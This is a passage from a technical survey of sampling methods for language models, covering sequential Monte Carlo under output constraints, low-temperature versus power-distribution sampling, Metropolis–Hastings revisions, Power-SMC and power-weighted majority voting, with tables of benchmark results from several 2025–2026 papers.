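Training data for it would be easy to collect. If the token-level sampler continues s to the end of a text, the product of the local normalizers along the way is an unbiased estimate of O(s). Each finished text provides one training example for every partial text it contains, and training requires neither a reward model nor samples from the target. If the models disagree strongly, these products would vary a lot, making the examples noisy.

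On the tasks that Chan and colleagues studied, a learned twist could save only a modest amount of time. A perfect twist would let one particle replace ten, which for Llama would reduce 4.62 seconds to about 1.93 plus the time to evaluate the twist. Training one is more worthwhile if the models' disagreements show up late in long texts, because resampling on prefix probabilities can't anticipate them. But O(s) depends on the exponents, so a twist trained for one balance between the models would be wrong for another unless the network received the exponents as an input. That makes it less convenient to choose the balance at the time of use.

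*MAVIS* (2025) trains a separate value model for each reward and combines their predictions at every token, so the balance between rewards stays adjustable. To save compute, it evaluates only the tokens that are most likely under the reference model. Even if each value model were exact for its own reward, the weighted sum would be the same Σ wᵢVᵢ(sa) that MOD uses implicitly, with the same error. Better training of the individual models can't remove this error, because the sum leaves out how the rewards trade off against each other. Importance weights could correct it afterwards if the sampler kept track of them.

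### Separately aligned models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied SMC to a product of separately aligned models. Chan and colleagues combined general instruction-tuned models to improve accuracy. These models do not represent different rewards, and those from different developers also lack a common base model, so the derivation from a weighted sum of rewards does not apply. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues use SMC with a reward, but on a single model.

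Aligned versions of the same base model would be technically easier to combine than models from different developers, because they share a tokenizer and the sampler can work with tokens, avoiding the slow conversion to bytes. It is unknown how much such models disagree over a whole response, and therefore how uneven the weights would become. Balancing goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness usually involves open-ended replies, which can be much longer than a database query. Chan and colleagues did not test open-ended generation, and they note that their findings may not hold for larger models or models trained specifically for reasoning.

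## Output constraints: what weighting, reranking and resampling each add

In the ensembles that Chan and colleagues tested, weighting improved accuracy and resampling added almost nothing. Output constraints are a good way to test whether this holds elsewhere, because a program can check whether a query parses or a molecule is chemically valid, and researchers have added the corrections one at a time.

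The usual starting point for hard constraints is token masking, which applies the constraint one token at a time. It keeps the text valid but shifts probability towards openings with few valid continuations. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, describe a model that must continue "The Fed says" without using any word of more than five letters. With masking, one continuation ran "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" and got stuck. The fragment "mortg" is within the limit, but nearly every natural way to continue it breaks the rule. The target therefore gives this opening very little probability, but masking only rescales the probabilities of the next token, which leaves the opening as likely as before.

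Lew and colleagues proposed SMC steering as the remedy. Their sampler multiplies each particle's weight by the local normalizer, which is tiny after "mortg", so resampling tends to drop that particle. They also explain that beam search is no substitute because it looks for the single most probable text. With a wide beam, it continued "The Fed says" with just "no". That continuation has a probability of about one in 125,000, but each longer text is even less probable because so many of them share the remaining probability.

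### Cheap checks in the proposal, costly checks in the weights

Masking needs a verdict on every token in the vocabulary at every step. A parser can provide this quickly, but nobody can afford to run a program 100,000 times per token. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, therefore divide the checks by cost. Cheap checks go into the proposal as a mask. Costly checks examine only the token that the sampler has drawn, and change the weight:

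w ← w · L(s) · c(sa) / c(s)

Here L(s) is the mask's local normalizer, which corrects the masking bias, and c is the slow check's score for a partial text. The ratio c(sa) / c(s) works as a hand-written twist that needs no training. For a yes-or-no check, the ratio is 1 until the check fails and then 0, so the next resampling step removes the particle.

Loula and colleagues tested the method on four tasks:

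| Task | Model | Cheap check | Costly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference: write an agent's goal in a planning language | Llama 3.1 8B | Syntax | Simulate a known plan and compare the result with the goal so far |
| Molecules: write a drug-like molecule in a text notation | Llama 3.1 8B | Syntax | Validate the partial molecule |
| Data science: write Python code | Llama, 70B | None | Run the code so far on a test case and look for errors |
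| Text-to-SQL | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Syntax | Check that the columns belong to the queried tables |

In the Python task, the sampler extends each particle by a whole line between rounds, so that resampling compares programs at the same stage.

### The corrections one at a time

The table below gives the results with ten particles. Scores for molecules are average drug-likeness, from 0 to 1. All other scores are accuracies, measured by weight as for the ensembles.

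| Method | Goal inference | Molecules | Data science | Text-to-SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Masking | 0.086 | 0.189 | – | 0.559 |
| Masking and weights | 0.083 | 0.228 | – | 0.597 |
| Masking, weights and resampling | 0.401 | 0.205 | – | 0.596 |
| Masking, then reranking by the costly check | 0.289 | 0.392 | – | 0.581 |
| Masking, weights and costly check | 0.257 | 0.404 | 0.346 | 0.618 |
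| Full SMC | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

The model already writes grammatical Python, so Loula and colleagues used no mask for data science, which is why that column has gaps. With no masking bias to correct, the 0.346 comes from reranking alone.

The compute-intensive check gives the largest improvement over masking in goal inference and molecules, even when applied only to finished texts. In text-to-SQL, correcting for the mask raises accuracy more than the check does. The weights raise it from 0.559 to 0.597 without the column check and from 0.581 to 0.618 with it. More samples don't close this gap. With 50 texts, reranking reaches 0.585 and weighting 0.626. Reranking by a yes-or-no check picks at random among the texts that pass. With more texts, it therefore converges to the masked distribution restricted to passing texts, which still has the masking bias.

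On the goal inference and molecule tasks, adding the weights to reranking makes no clear difference. Loula and colleagues suggest that masking may distort formal languages less than ordinary prose.

Resampling improves three of the four tasks and leaves text-to-SQL unchanged. Task difficulty may explain the difference. In text-to-SQL, a single masked text is correct 56% of the time, so ten independent attempts usually include several correct ones. In goal inference the rate is 9%, and ten attempts often include none. Resampling can replace failing attempts partway through, when a better text can still be written.

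The 0.401 for goal inference without the computationally intensive check looks doubtful. If correct, it means that resampling on syntax alone adds 32 points. But weighting targets the same distribution with or without resampling, so the two accuracies should converge as the number of particles grows. With 50 particles they are further apart, at 0.595 with resampling and 0.069 without. With a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, resampling on syntax alone reaches only 0.052. Plain weighting may still be far from its target at 50 particles, but the result needs replication.

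Loula and colleagues repeated the experiment with models about an eighth of the size. Full SMC on the small model beat the larger model without SMC on three tasks, for instance by 0.517 to 0.189 on molecules, but lost by 0.348 to 0.559 on text-to-SQL. However, the larger model did not have the computationally demanding checks, some of which are very informative. The goal-inference check simulates a ground-truth plan, and the data science check runs the test case that later helps to grade the program. A good checker can thus make up for a smaller model, but the comparison does not isolate the benefit of better sampling.

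### Closeness to the target and accuracy

Loula and colleagues argue that these gains come from sampling closer to the target. For one problem per task, they ran each method 100 times and estimated log Z − KL(q ‖ σ), which is higher when the sampler is closer to the target. Leaving out the weights significantly lowered the estimate in all four tasks. Adding resampling significantly raised it in goal inference and data science but not in text-to-SQL, which matches the accuracy results.

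The molecule task is an exception, since resampling raised the score from 0.404 to 0.577 without a significant change in closeness. Testing a single problem per task also gives little evidence for a general link.

In a second test, covering all the problems, Loula and colleagues grouped equivalent outputs, added up each group's weights, and correlated the totals with the scores. In goal inference, the correlation rose from 0.14 with weights from syntax alone to 0.79 with full SMC. For molecules it rose from 0.22 to 0.83, and in data science only from 0.22 to 0.37. In text-to-SQL it was about 0.8 for every weighted method. An answer's weight can therefore measure confidence in some tasks. Part of the correlation is automatic, because an output that fails the compute-intensive check gets zero weight and is usually wrong.

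### Particles and running time

The next table compares weighting alone with full SMC at three particle counts. Both methods use the compute-intensive check, and the data science results here come from the 8B model.

| Task | Weights, 5 | Weights, 10 | Weights, 50 | SMC, 5 | SMC, 10 | SMC, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference | 0.216 | 0.257 | 0.393 | 0.319 | 0.419 | 0.611 |
| Molecules | 0.411 | 0.404 | 0.389 | 0.552 | 0.577 | 0.569 |
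| Data science | 0.204 | 0.223 | 0.218 | 0.224 | 0.285 | 0.292 |
| Text-to-SQL | 0.611 | 0.618 | 0.626 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.622 |

In goal inference, SMC with ten particles does slightly better than weighting with 50, and both methods are still improving as particles are added. In text-to-SQL, five particles are enough for either method.

The computationally intensive checks took from 0.3 milliseconds per token for molecules to 31 milliseconds per token for SQL. They often run on a CPU, and many need to rerun only when a clause or statement ends. Loula and colleagues call the overhead minimal, but they count only the checks and the resampling, not the forward passes for ten particles.

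### Masking without checking every token

*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) shows how to include slow checks in the proposal as well. Its sampler draws a token from the base model and checks only that one. If the token is invalid, the sampler excludes it and draws again from the rest. The first valid token has exactly the distribution that full masking would give.

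An invalid token of probability p is drawn before the first valid token with probability p / (p + L(s)), where L(s) is the total probability of the valid tokens. It is therefore unlikely to be checked unless p is close to L(s) or larger. Suppose the valid tokens have a total probability of 1%, one invalid token has 90%, and 90,000 other invalid tokens share the remaining 9% equally. The sampler then makes about ten rejections on average. It would make 99 if it didn't cross off rejected tokens, and full masking would check the entire vocabulary.

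The importance weight still requires L(s), which this procedure never adds up. SMC remains valid with an unbiased estimate, however, and a second round of draws provides one. The sampler keeps the rejected tokens crossed off and draws until it finds a valid token again. If R is the total probability of the tokens that it rejected in the first round, and n is the number of rejections in both rounds, the estimate is

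(1 − R) / (n + 1)

Suppose one invalid token has probability 0.4 and all the others are valid, so L(s) is 0.6. The estimate is 1 if neither round draws the invalid token (probability 0.36), 0.5 if the second round does (0.24), and 0.3 if the first does (0.40). The expected estimate is 0.36 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.6, which equals L(s).

On a pattern-matching task, this sampler took 0.13 seconds per text and full masking took 6.91, a speedup of about 50 times with no loss of accuracy. The sampler typically checked two or three tokens per step, and it needs fewer checks the better the base model already follows the constraint. The speedup applies to checks that have no shortcut such as a precomputed mask. Existing tools precompute much of the mask for regular expressions and many programming-language grammars, so the gain there is probably much smaller.

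Lipkin and colleagues then used the sampler as the proposal in SMC with five particles. The table gives accuracy (drug-likeness for molecules) and seconds per problem. "Filtering" means generating ten complete texts from the base model and discarding the invalid ones.

| Task | One masked text | Filtering, 10 texts | SMC, 5 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-SQL | 0.569 (1.07 s) | 0.600 (2.76 s) | 0.608 (5.33 s) |
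| JSON | 0.781 (3.78 s) | 0.845 (6.24 s) | 0.903 (10.51 s) |
| Goal inference | 0.180 (0.77 s) | 0.205 (4.55 s) | 0.528 (2.62 s) |
| Molecules | 0.568 (0.58 s) | 0.539 (1.96 s) | 0.568 (1.52 s) |
| Pattern matching | 0.993 (0.13 s) | 0.781 (0.28 s) | 0.990 (0.36 s) |

In goal inference, SMC is both faster and far more accurate than filtering. In text-to-SQL, filtering does almost as well in half the time.

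SMC does no better than sampling a single text with masking on the molecule and pattern-matching tasks. The check in both tasks is exact, meaning that it allows a partial text only if some valid completion exists, so masking never reaches a dead end. Masking can still distort the probabilities of valid texts, but the pattern-matching score measures only validity, so it doesn't reflect this distortion.

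In their molecule ablation, Loula and colleagues scored 0.189 when they masked for syntax alone, and needed ten particles with resampling to reach 0.577. Lipkin and colleagues used the same model and validation library but moved the validator into the proposal, and reached 0.568 with a single text. Most of the benefit of resampling on this task therefore came from compensating for a proposal that left out a check that was practical to include.

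### What a prefix can reveal

Hard constraints are easier to sample under than a reward that arrives only at the end, because a check can often show that a partial text is already invalid. Once a query refers to a column that its tables don't have, no completion can be valid, and the sampler can drop the particle without estimating how the text will turn out, as it would have to with a final reward. But a partial text that passes the check may still be unlikely to reach a valid ending, as "mortg" shows, so the weights are still necessary.

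Some hard constraints rule out almost no unfinished texts. If a text must contain a certain phrase, for example, the phrase can almost always still be added later. Such a constraint acts like a final reward, so the sampler needs a twist.

*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues, 2026) uses handwritten twists of this kind in chatbots for learners of English. The chatbot's replies must use a given construction, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb in -ing. At each token, a simple text search looks for "enjoy" and reduces a penalty once the word appears. The penalty never reduces a particle's weight to zero, since the word may still come. When the reply is complete, a parser checks that the right kind of verb follows, and the result replaces the penalty. The chatbot samples tokens from the base model and returns the particle with the highest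 weight.

Given a detailed prompt, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2 model used the required construction in 58% of its replies with one particle and 98% with eight. An earlier study, using prompts and an extra validation step, reported 96% for a model 140 times larger. McCurdy and colleagues used another language model to judge the replies, but eleven human raters found the same trend in a small sample, where the rate rose from 35% with one particle to 98% with sixteen.

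To measure what the penalty contributes, they also generated complete replies without it and kept only those that passed the parser. With eight replies, this baseline scored 82%, compared with 98% for SMC. The real difference is probably smaller, because SMC also led by 58% to 36% with one reply, when there is nothing to resample. That gap likely arises because any reply the parser rejects counts as a failure in the baseline, even if the judge would have accepted it.

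The method also works for several constructions at once. When Llama 3.1 8B had to include six, it produced 38% of them with one particle and 67% with eight. A larger model, GPT-5.4, wrote the scoring programs for this experiment, and the researchers revised eight of the 29 by hand. FUDGE, which guides decoding with a trained classifier for each construction, reached 65% from a single text but, unlike the programs, needed labelled examples.

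More particles make the chatbot slower. At 32 particles, the smaller models still produced more than 100 words per minute, but Llama 3.1 8B produced only 60, slower than the 70 to 90 words per minute that second-language learners read.

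## Sharpening one model: power distributions and low temperature

In the constraint experiments, a program indicated which texts were good. Local-normalization bias also appears when a sampler uses only a model's own probabilities to make likely texts more likely.

The power distribution raises the probability of each complete text to a power α greater than 1:

σ(x) = p0(x)^α / Z

This is a target of the usual form, with φ(x) = p0(x)^(α−1) as the potential. Low-temperature sampling applies the same power to one token at a time:

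q(a | s) = p0(a | s)^α / L(s), where L(s) = Σ p0(b | s)^α, summed over all tokens b

The temperature is 1/α, so α = 4 corresponds to a temperature of 0.25. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that low-temperature sampling is not equivalent to sampling from the power distribution, although the two are commonly assumed to be.

Suppose α = 2 and a model's texts begin with a (probability 0.45) or b (0.55). Only one completion can follow a, while two equally likely ones can follow b.

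| Text | Base model | Squared | Power distribution | Low temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, only completion | 0.450 | 0.2025 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| b, one completion | 0.275 | 0.0756 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| b, the other | 0.275 | 0.0756 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Low temperature squares 0.45 and 0.55 without regard to what follows, so it favours b even more than the base model does. The power distribution favours a, which leads to the single most likely text.

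The power distribution and low-temperature sampling can differ almost completely. If *a* has probability 0.1 and one certain completion, while *b* has probability 0.9 and a million equally likely completions, samples from the power distribution begin with *a* 99.99% of the time, and low-temperature samples only 1.2%. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), whose *Reasoning with Sampling* shares its main title with Karan and Du's paper, note that two tokens are enough to make the distance between the distributions arbitrarily large.

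### The missing factor

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, write the correct next-token rule as a corrected form of low temperature. The probability of token a is proportional to

p0(a | s)^α · ζ(sa), where ζ(sa) = Σ p0(c | sa)^α, summed over all completions c

In the example, ζ is 1 after a and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 after b, which raises the probability of a from 0.40 to 0.57. The optimal twist for this target is p0(s)^(α−1) · ζ(s). A sampler computes p0(s) as it generates s, so only ζ(s) is hard to compute.

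ζ measures how concentrated the continuations are. With m equally likely completions it equals m^(1−α), which for ten completions and α = 4 is 0.001. Compared with the power distribution, low temperature therefore overweights such an opening a thousandfold relative to one with a single certain completion. The calculation is the same whether the ten completions are different arguments or ten wordings of one argument.

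This target is of interest because several studies suggest that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks mainly concentrates a model's probability on solutions that were already likely under the base model. If so, sampling from a sharpened base model might achieve much of the same effect without the additional training.

Ji and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that has to add 2 and 2. It starts by planning with probability 0.4 and is then right 95% of the time, or starts by guessing with probability 0.6 and is then right 55% of the time. The base model is therefore right 71% of the time. At α = 4, sampling at low temperature produces a plan in only 16% of texts and a right answer in 74%, while sampling from the power distribution produces a plan in 55% and a right answer in 86%.

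### Regenerating and accepting or rejecting

Markovic-Voronov and colleagues used a Metropolis–Hastings test to rewrite duplicate particles. Karan and Du build their whole sampler on it. The sampler keeps one text, picks a random position, regenerates everything after that position at temperature 1/α, and then either accepts the new version or keeps the old one. The general acceptance rule compares the target scores of the two versions and corrects for how likely the proposal was to produce each. With this proposal, the powered probabilities cancel and leave

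acceptance probability = min(1, Λ(new) / Λ(old))

where Λ is the product of the local normalizers L(s) over the regenerated part. In the example, suppose the sampler always regenerates from the first token. It accepts every move from b to a, because the ratio is 2, and half the moves from a to b. These moves balance when 57% of texts begin with a, as the target requires.

For a long text, a poor starting point could make this process extremely slow. Karan and Du therefore add 192 tokens at a time and attempt ten revisions after each block, each of which can start anywhere in the text so far. They set α to 4 and the maximum length to 3,072 tokens.

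They tested three models on MATH500 (500 competition problems), HumanEval (164 programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (198 multiple-choice, graduate-level science questions). The table also includes versions of the models after reinforcement learning on mathematics with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). All figures are the percentage of single answers that were correct.

| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary decoding | Low temperature | Metropolis–Hastings | GRPO |
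|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
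| | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

On MATH500, most of the gain over ordinary decoding comes from low temperature, which adds almost no computation. Correcting the bias of low-temperature sampling adds another three to eight points. The 60-point lead over GRPO on HumanEval with Phi is weak evidence for power sampling, because GRPO training had made that model worse than its base model.

Power sampling does better than GRPO when a user draws several answers per problem. On MATH500, the share of problems with at least one correct answer soon levels off for GRPO as the number of answers grows, but keeps rising for power sampling until it matches the base model's.

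The main disadvantage is speed. Karan and Du estimate that an answer of 679 tokens, their average on MATH500, requires generating 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary decoding. Their formula drops terms that matter at this length. The fuller formula in *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) gives about 12 times as many. The revisions must also run one after another, and in Azizi and colleagues' measurements the method took 10 to 43 times as long as ordinary decoding.

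### Estimating the factor from short rollouts

Scalable Power Sampling, from January 2026, estimates ζ instead of revising finished text. ζ(sa) is the average of p0(c | sa)^(α−1) over completions c that the base model generates after sa. For each of the eight most likely next tokens, Ji and colleagues generate eight continuations (rollouts) and average their probabilities raised to the power α−1. They then draw a token with probability proportional to p0(a | s)^α times this estimate.

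In the two-way example, one rollout after each token gives the exact value. Real rollouts vary much more. At α = 4 the estimate averages cubed probabilities, so if two rollouts differ by 5 nats in log-probability, one counts about three million times as much as the other. The most probable of the eight rollouts then determines almost the entire estimate, which omits any more probable continuation that wasn't sampled. Shorter rollouts reduce the spread but leave out everything beyond their horizon.

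Dividing by a sum of noisy estimates also biases the token probabilities, for the same reason that selecting one text from a small weighted set does. Ji and colleagues reduce this bias with the jackknife, a standard method that recomputes the result with each rollout left out in turn and uses the differences to cancel the largest error term. With M rollouts per token, the remaining bias shrinks as 1/M² instead of 1/M. Without the jackknife, accuracy was 4.29% lower on average.

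Running 64 rollouts at every token of a 679-token answer would take more than 43,000 rollouts, so the practical version works with blocks of 192 tokens. On MATH500 it scored 70.8% with Qwen2.5-7B and 75.8% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, about the same as Metropolis–Hastings. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it took 0.22 minutes per problem, compared with 2.5 for Metropolis–Hastings. Azizi and colleagues cite a running time for this method of 2.5 to 3.5 times that of ordinary decoding.

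Ji and colleagues report a much larger lead over Metropolis–Hastings on HumanEval with Qwen2.5-7B, 75.6% to 62.2%. Their baseline figures for the Qwen models are identical to Karan and Du's, so they probably did not rerun the baselines. When Azizi and colleagues ran Metropolis–Hastings with the same model in their own setup, it scored 76.2%. The lead may therefore come from differences in prompts or answer checking.

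Two other baselines scored higher than the rollout method on some benchmarks. On GPQA with DeepSeek-Math-7B, low-temperature sampling scored 43.0%, compared with 36.4% for the rollout method and 34.5% for Metropolis–Hastings. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a majority vote over 16 ordinary answers scored 78.9%, three points more than the rollout method.

### Low temperature as a proposal for particles

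Power-SMC, from February 2026, does without rollouts. It extends 64 particles in parallel, and the incremental weight for drawing token a after partial text s is

wₜ = p0(a | s)^α / q(a | s)

Azizi and colleagues draw tokens at temperature 1/α. This is the proposal induced by the twist p0(s)^(α−1), the part of the optimal twist that needs no estimation. The weight is therefore the local normalizer L(s), which does not depend on the token drawn.

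Low-temperature sampling thus generates the tokens, and the weights correct for its bias. In the example, about 401 of 1,000 particles begin with a and 599 with b. The next local normalizer is 1 after a and 0.5 after b, so the two groups have total weights of 401 and 299.5, and a again receives 57% of the total weight.

L(s) is close to 1 when the model is nearly certain of the next token. At α = 4, a choice between two equally likely tokens multiplies a particle's weight by one eighth. Particles that pass through uncertain steps therefore lose weight quickly, and on MATH500 the effective sample size fell to 14.5 within 64 tokens. Azizi and colleagues slow this loss by raising α gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens, adjusting the weights so that the final target stays the same. This increased the effective sample size at 64 tokens to 27.5 and the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from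 74.0% to 76.2%. Ramping over 400 tokens gave a lower accuracy of 75.4%, because particles could get further into a bad strategy before their weights differed from those of better particles.

Power-SMC checks the effective sample size every 64 tokens and resamples if it is below 32. When resampling replaces one particle with a copy of another, the copy also needs the original's key-value cache, which stores intermediate results. Power-SMC therefore reorders the caches so that each particle has the cache of the one it was copied from.

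It also avoids unnecessary copies. The model processes the prompt once and shares the result among all particles. After resampling, the 64 particles have only about 14 distinct parents, so the program keeps 14 caches and duplicates one only when its particles draw different tokens. Temporary memory use peaks at the equivalent of 78 caches instead of 128. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, total memory peaked at 18.4 gigabytes, compared with 15.5 for a single text.

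The table shows accuracy on MATH500, with running time relative to ordinary decoding in brackets.

| Model | Ordinary decoding | Low temperature | Metropolis–Hastings | Power-SMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 (1.24×) | 70.6 (28.3×) | 71.5 (1.61×) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 (1.00×) | 74.8 (18.2×) | 76.1 (1.46×) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0 | 47.8 (0.91×) | 50.8 (16.1×) | 51.4 (3.14×) |
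| Qwen3-4B | 73.6 | 74.0 (0.97×) | 76.2 (19.3×) | 77.8 (1.55×) |

Azizi and colleagues also tested on GSM8K, GPQA and HumanEval. Power-SMC had the highest accuracy of the training-free methods in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and the three exceptions were all on GPQA.

The speedup depends on spare hardware capacity, because 64 particles still require 64 times as many forward passes as ordinary decoding. That is more than Metropolis–Hastings needs for an answer of typical MATH500 length, so a provider whose processors are already busy with other users' requests would lose much of the advantage.

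Resampling helped more here than in the ensembles of Chan and colleagues, where it made almost no difference. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, low-temperature sampling scored 69.0%, weighting 64 finished texts scored 72.6%, and weighting with resampling scored 76.2%. A MATH500 answer has hundreds of tokens, over which the weights can become unequal.

### Where to cut

Metropolis–Hastings can be slow because most revisions start too late in the text. If a model chooses between two methods of proof 20 tokens into a 700-token answer, a revision from a uniformly random token starts early enough to change that choice only about 3% of the time. The other revisions rewrite details of the same proof.

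Zhou and colleagues tend to cut where the model's uncertainty has just increased. They compute the entropy of each next-token distribution, take its increase over the previous token (or zero if it fell), and choose a cut with probability proportional to the fourth power of that increase. Generation already computes the distributions needed for these entropies. Since the probability of choosing a given cut now depends on the text, the acceptance rule includes the ratio of that cut's probability in the new text to its probability in the old text, which keeps the target distribution the same.

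To check that these positions are decision points, they repeatedly regenerated MATH500 answers from places with large and small entropy increases. The number of distinct final answers per regeneration was 0.63 after large increases and 0.47 after small ones. They also prove that entropy cuts give a speedup in an idealized tree of roughly equally good choices, where the number of revisions needed grows with the number of decisions in a text. With uniform cuts, it grows at least in proportion to the text's length divided by the position of the first decision.

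Zhou and colleagues compared the power samplers in one setup, using their own implementations of the particle and rollout methods. The table shows each sampler's accuracy averaged over five models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. AIME26 is a difficult mathematics competition from 2026.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AIME26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 48.6 | 38.4 | 29.7 | 2.8 |
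| Low temperature | 63.9 | 64.3 | 33.0 | 5.4 |
| Particles | 69.2 | 65.7 | 32.4 | 7.9 |
| Rollouts | 68.7 | 64.9 | 32.4 | 7.9 |
| Metropolis–Hastings, uniform cuts | 67.6 | 67.0 | 32.9 | 7.6 |
| Metropolis–Hastings, entropy cuts | 69.9 | 68.4 | 34.1 | 8.9 |

The differences between the power samplers are small, and their ranking changes from one benchmark to the next, except that entropy cuts come first. Zhou and colleagues had the most reason to tune entropy cuts well, since it is their own method, so its lead needs independent confirmation. Entropy cuts also beat best-of-n with a similar number of generated tokens in most comparisons. That baseline picked the answer with the highest average log-likelihood per token, and a majority vote might have been stronger.

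### A sampler that could not lengthen its texts

*Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified an error in the original Metropolis–Hastings implementation. When the implementation revises a text that has already ended, it regenerates only up to the text's current length. A revision can therefore shorten the text but never lengthen it, and the acceptance rule does not compensate for this.

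Their example has one ordinary token, a, and a stop token, each with probability 1/2 at every step, and a limit of two tokens. At α = 2, the target gives probability 2/3 to stopping immediately and 1/6 to each of the two longer texts. Once the faulty sampler accepts a one-token text, it can never return to two tokens. In the long run it stops immediately half the time and otherwise returns an unfinished a, which has no probability under the target. As revisions continue, the total variation distance between the sampler's distribution and the target, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of texts, tends to 1/2. The corrected version pads finished texts to the full length, so a revision can always regenerate up to the limit, and the distance tends to zero.

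Karan and Du therefore obtained their reported accuracies with a sampler that would not sample exactly from the power distribution even with unlimited revisions. The error on MATH500 was probably modest, because their power samples with Qwen2.5-Math-7B were longer on average than ordinary answers (679 tokens versus 600).

Theodoropoulos and colleagues use the corrected sampler in parallel power tempering, which they tested mainly on small models. It runs several chains at different values of α. Chains with a low α move easily between lines of reasoning, and a chain with a high α returns the answer. Neighbouring chains occasionally offer to exchange their texts. If x₁ is the text in the chain with the lower power α₁, and x₂ the text in the chain with the higher power α₂, they accept the exchange with probability

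min(1, exp[(α₂ − α₁) · (log p0(x₁) − log p0(x₂))])

The sharper chain thus always receives a more probable text. The exchange needs no further model calls, but each additional chain must generate its own revisions. Theodoropoulos and colleagues report that this method let Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, match or exceed frontier models. They took the frontier scores from other reports, so different test conditions may explain part of the result.

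### When the power distribution is the wrong target

Better cuts, more particles and the length correction all reduce sampling error. But if the power distribution itself favours wrong answers, a more accurate sampler returns those answers more reliably.

GPQA shows signs of this. In Zhou and colleagues' averages, three of the four power samplers did no better than low temperature, although they were designed to correct its bias. Intermediate values of α, around 4, worked best in tests by Karan and Du and by Ji and colleagues, so the most likely texts are not the most accurate ones.

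Length may be one reason. Each additional token multiplies a text's probability by at most one, and a high α magnifies the difference, so the target tends to favour short answers. Azizi and colleagues observe that strong sharpening from the first token tends to cut short the reasoning of Qwen3-4B, a model trained to reason at length. On HumanEval, the model scored 46.8% with ordinary decoding, 40.8% at low temperature, 45.7% with Metropolis–Hastings and 50.6% with Power-SMC. They credit Power-SMC's result to its gradual increase in α. The gradual increase doesn't change the target, so any benefit must come from how the 64 particles explore, and possibly from their failure to reach the target.

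*More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) studies majority voting over several sampled answers. The power distribution reweights each text according to its own probability, but a vote depends on the total probability of all the texts that lead to the same answer. Suppose three texts with probability 0.12 each give the correct answer, one text with probability 0.24 gives a wrong answer, and the remaining 40 texts, with probability 0.01 each, all give different answers from these and from one another.

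| | Correct answer | Main wrong answer | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Power distribution, α = 2 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Power distribution, α = 4 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.00 |

At α = 2, a single draw is right more often than before, but a vote over many draws now picks the wrong answer. At α = 4, single draws also get worse. Sampling error doesn't cause this failure, since the table gives the exact target probabilities. In one of Yang and colleagues' settings, power weights raised the average probability of a correct answer from 0.433 to 0.464 but lowered its average lead over the strongest wrong answer from 0.132 to −0.072.

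They also found that the same α changes some problems far more than others. For α close to 1, the divergence from the base model is approximately

KL(σ ‖ p0) ≈ (α − 1)² / 2 · (variance of log p0(x) under the base model)

This variance differs between problems, so an adjustment that is mild for one problem can put almost all the probability on a single text for another.

In their main experiment, they generated eight texts per problem from the base model and compared an unweighted vote with a vote in which each text had weight p0(x)³, the importance weight for α = 4. For BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, they replaced the vote with a similarity-based method. LiveAoPSBench contains olympiad-level mathematics problems, and PHYSICS contains university-level problems.

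| Benchmark | Model | One text | Equal weights | Power weights | SoftSat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | Nemotron 4B | 17.5 | 24.4 | 22.5 | 24.6 |
| | Qwen3.5 9B | 34.4 | 36.6 | 38.3 | 37.7 |
| | Ministral 8B | 29.1 | 33.4 | 34.8 | 34.9 |
| LiveAoPSBench | Nemotron 4B | 21.5 | 34.1 | 15.7 | 33.1 |
| | Qwen3.5 9B | 59.2 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| | Ministral 8B | 44.2 | 50.2 | 46.4 | 51.6 |
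| PHYSICS | Nemotron 4B | 18.9 | 23.9 | 16.9 | 23.6 |
| | Qwen3.5 9B | 69.4 | 72.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| | Ministral 8B | 36.0 | 43.2 | 39.3 | 43.7 |

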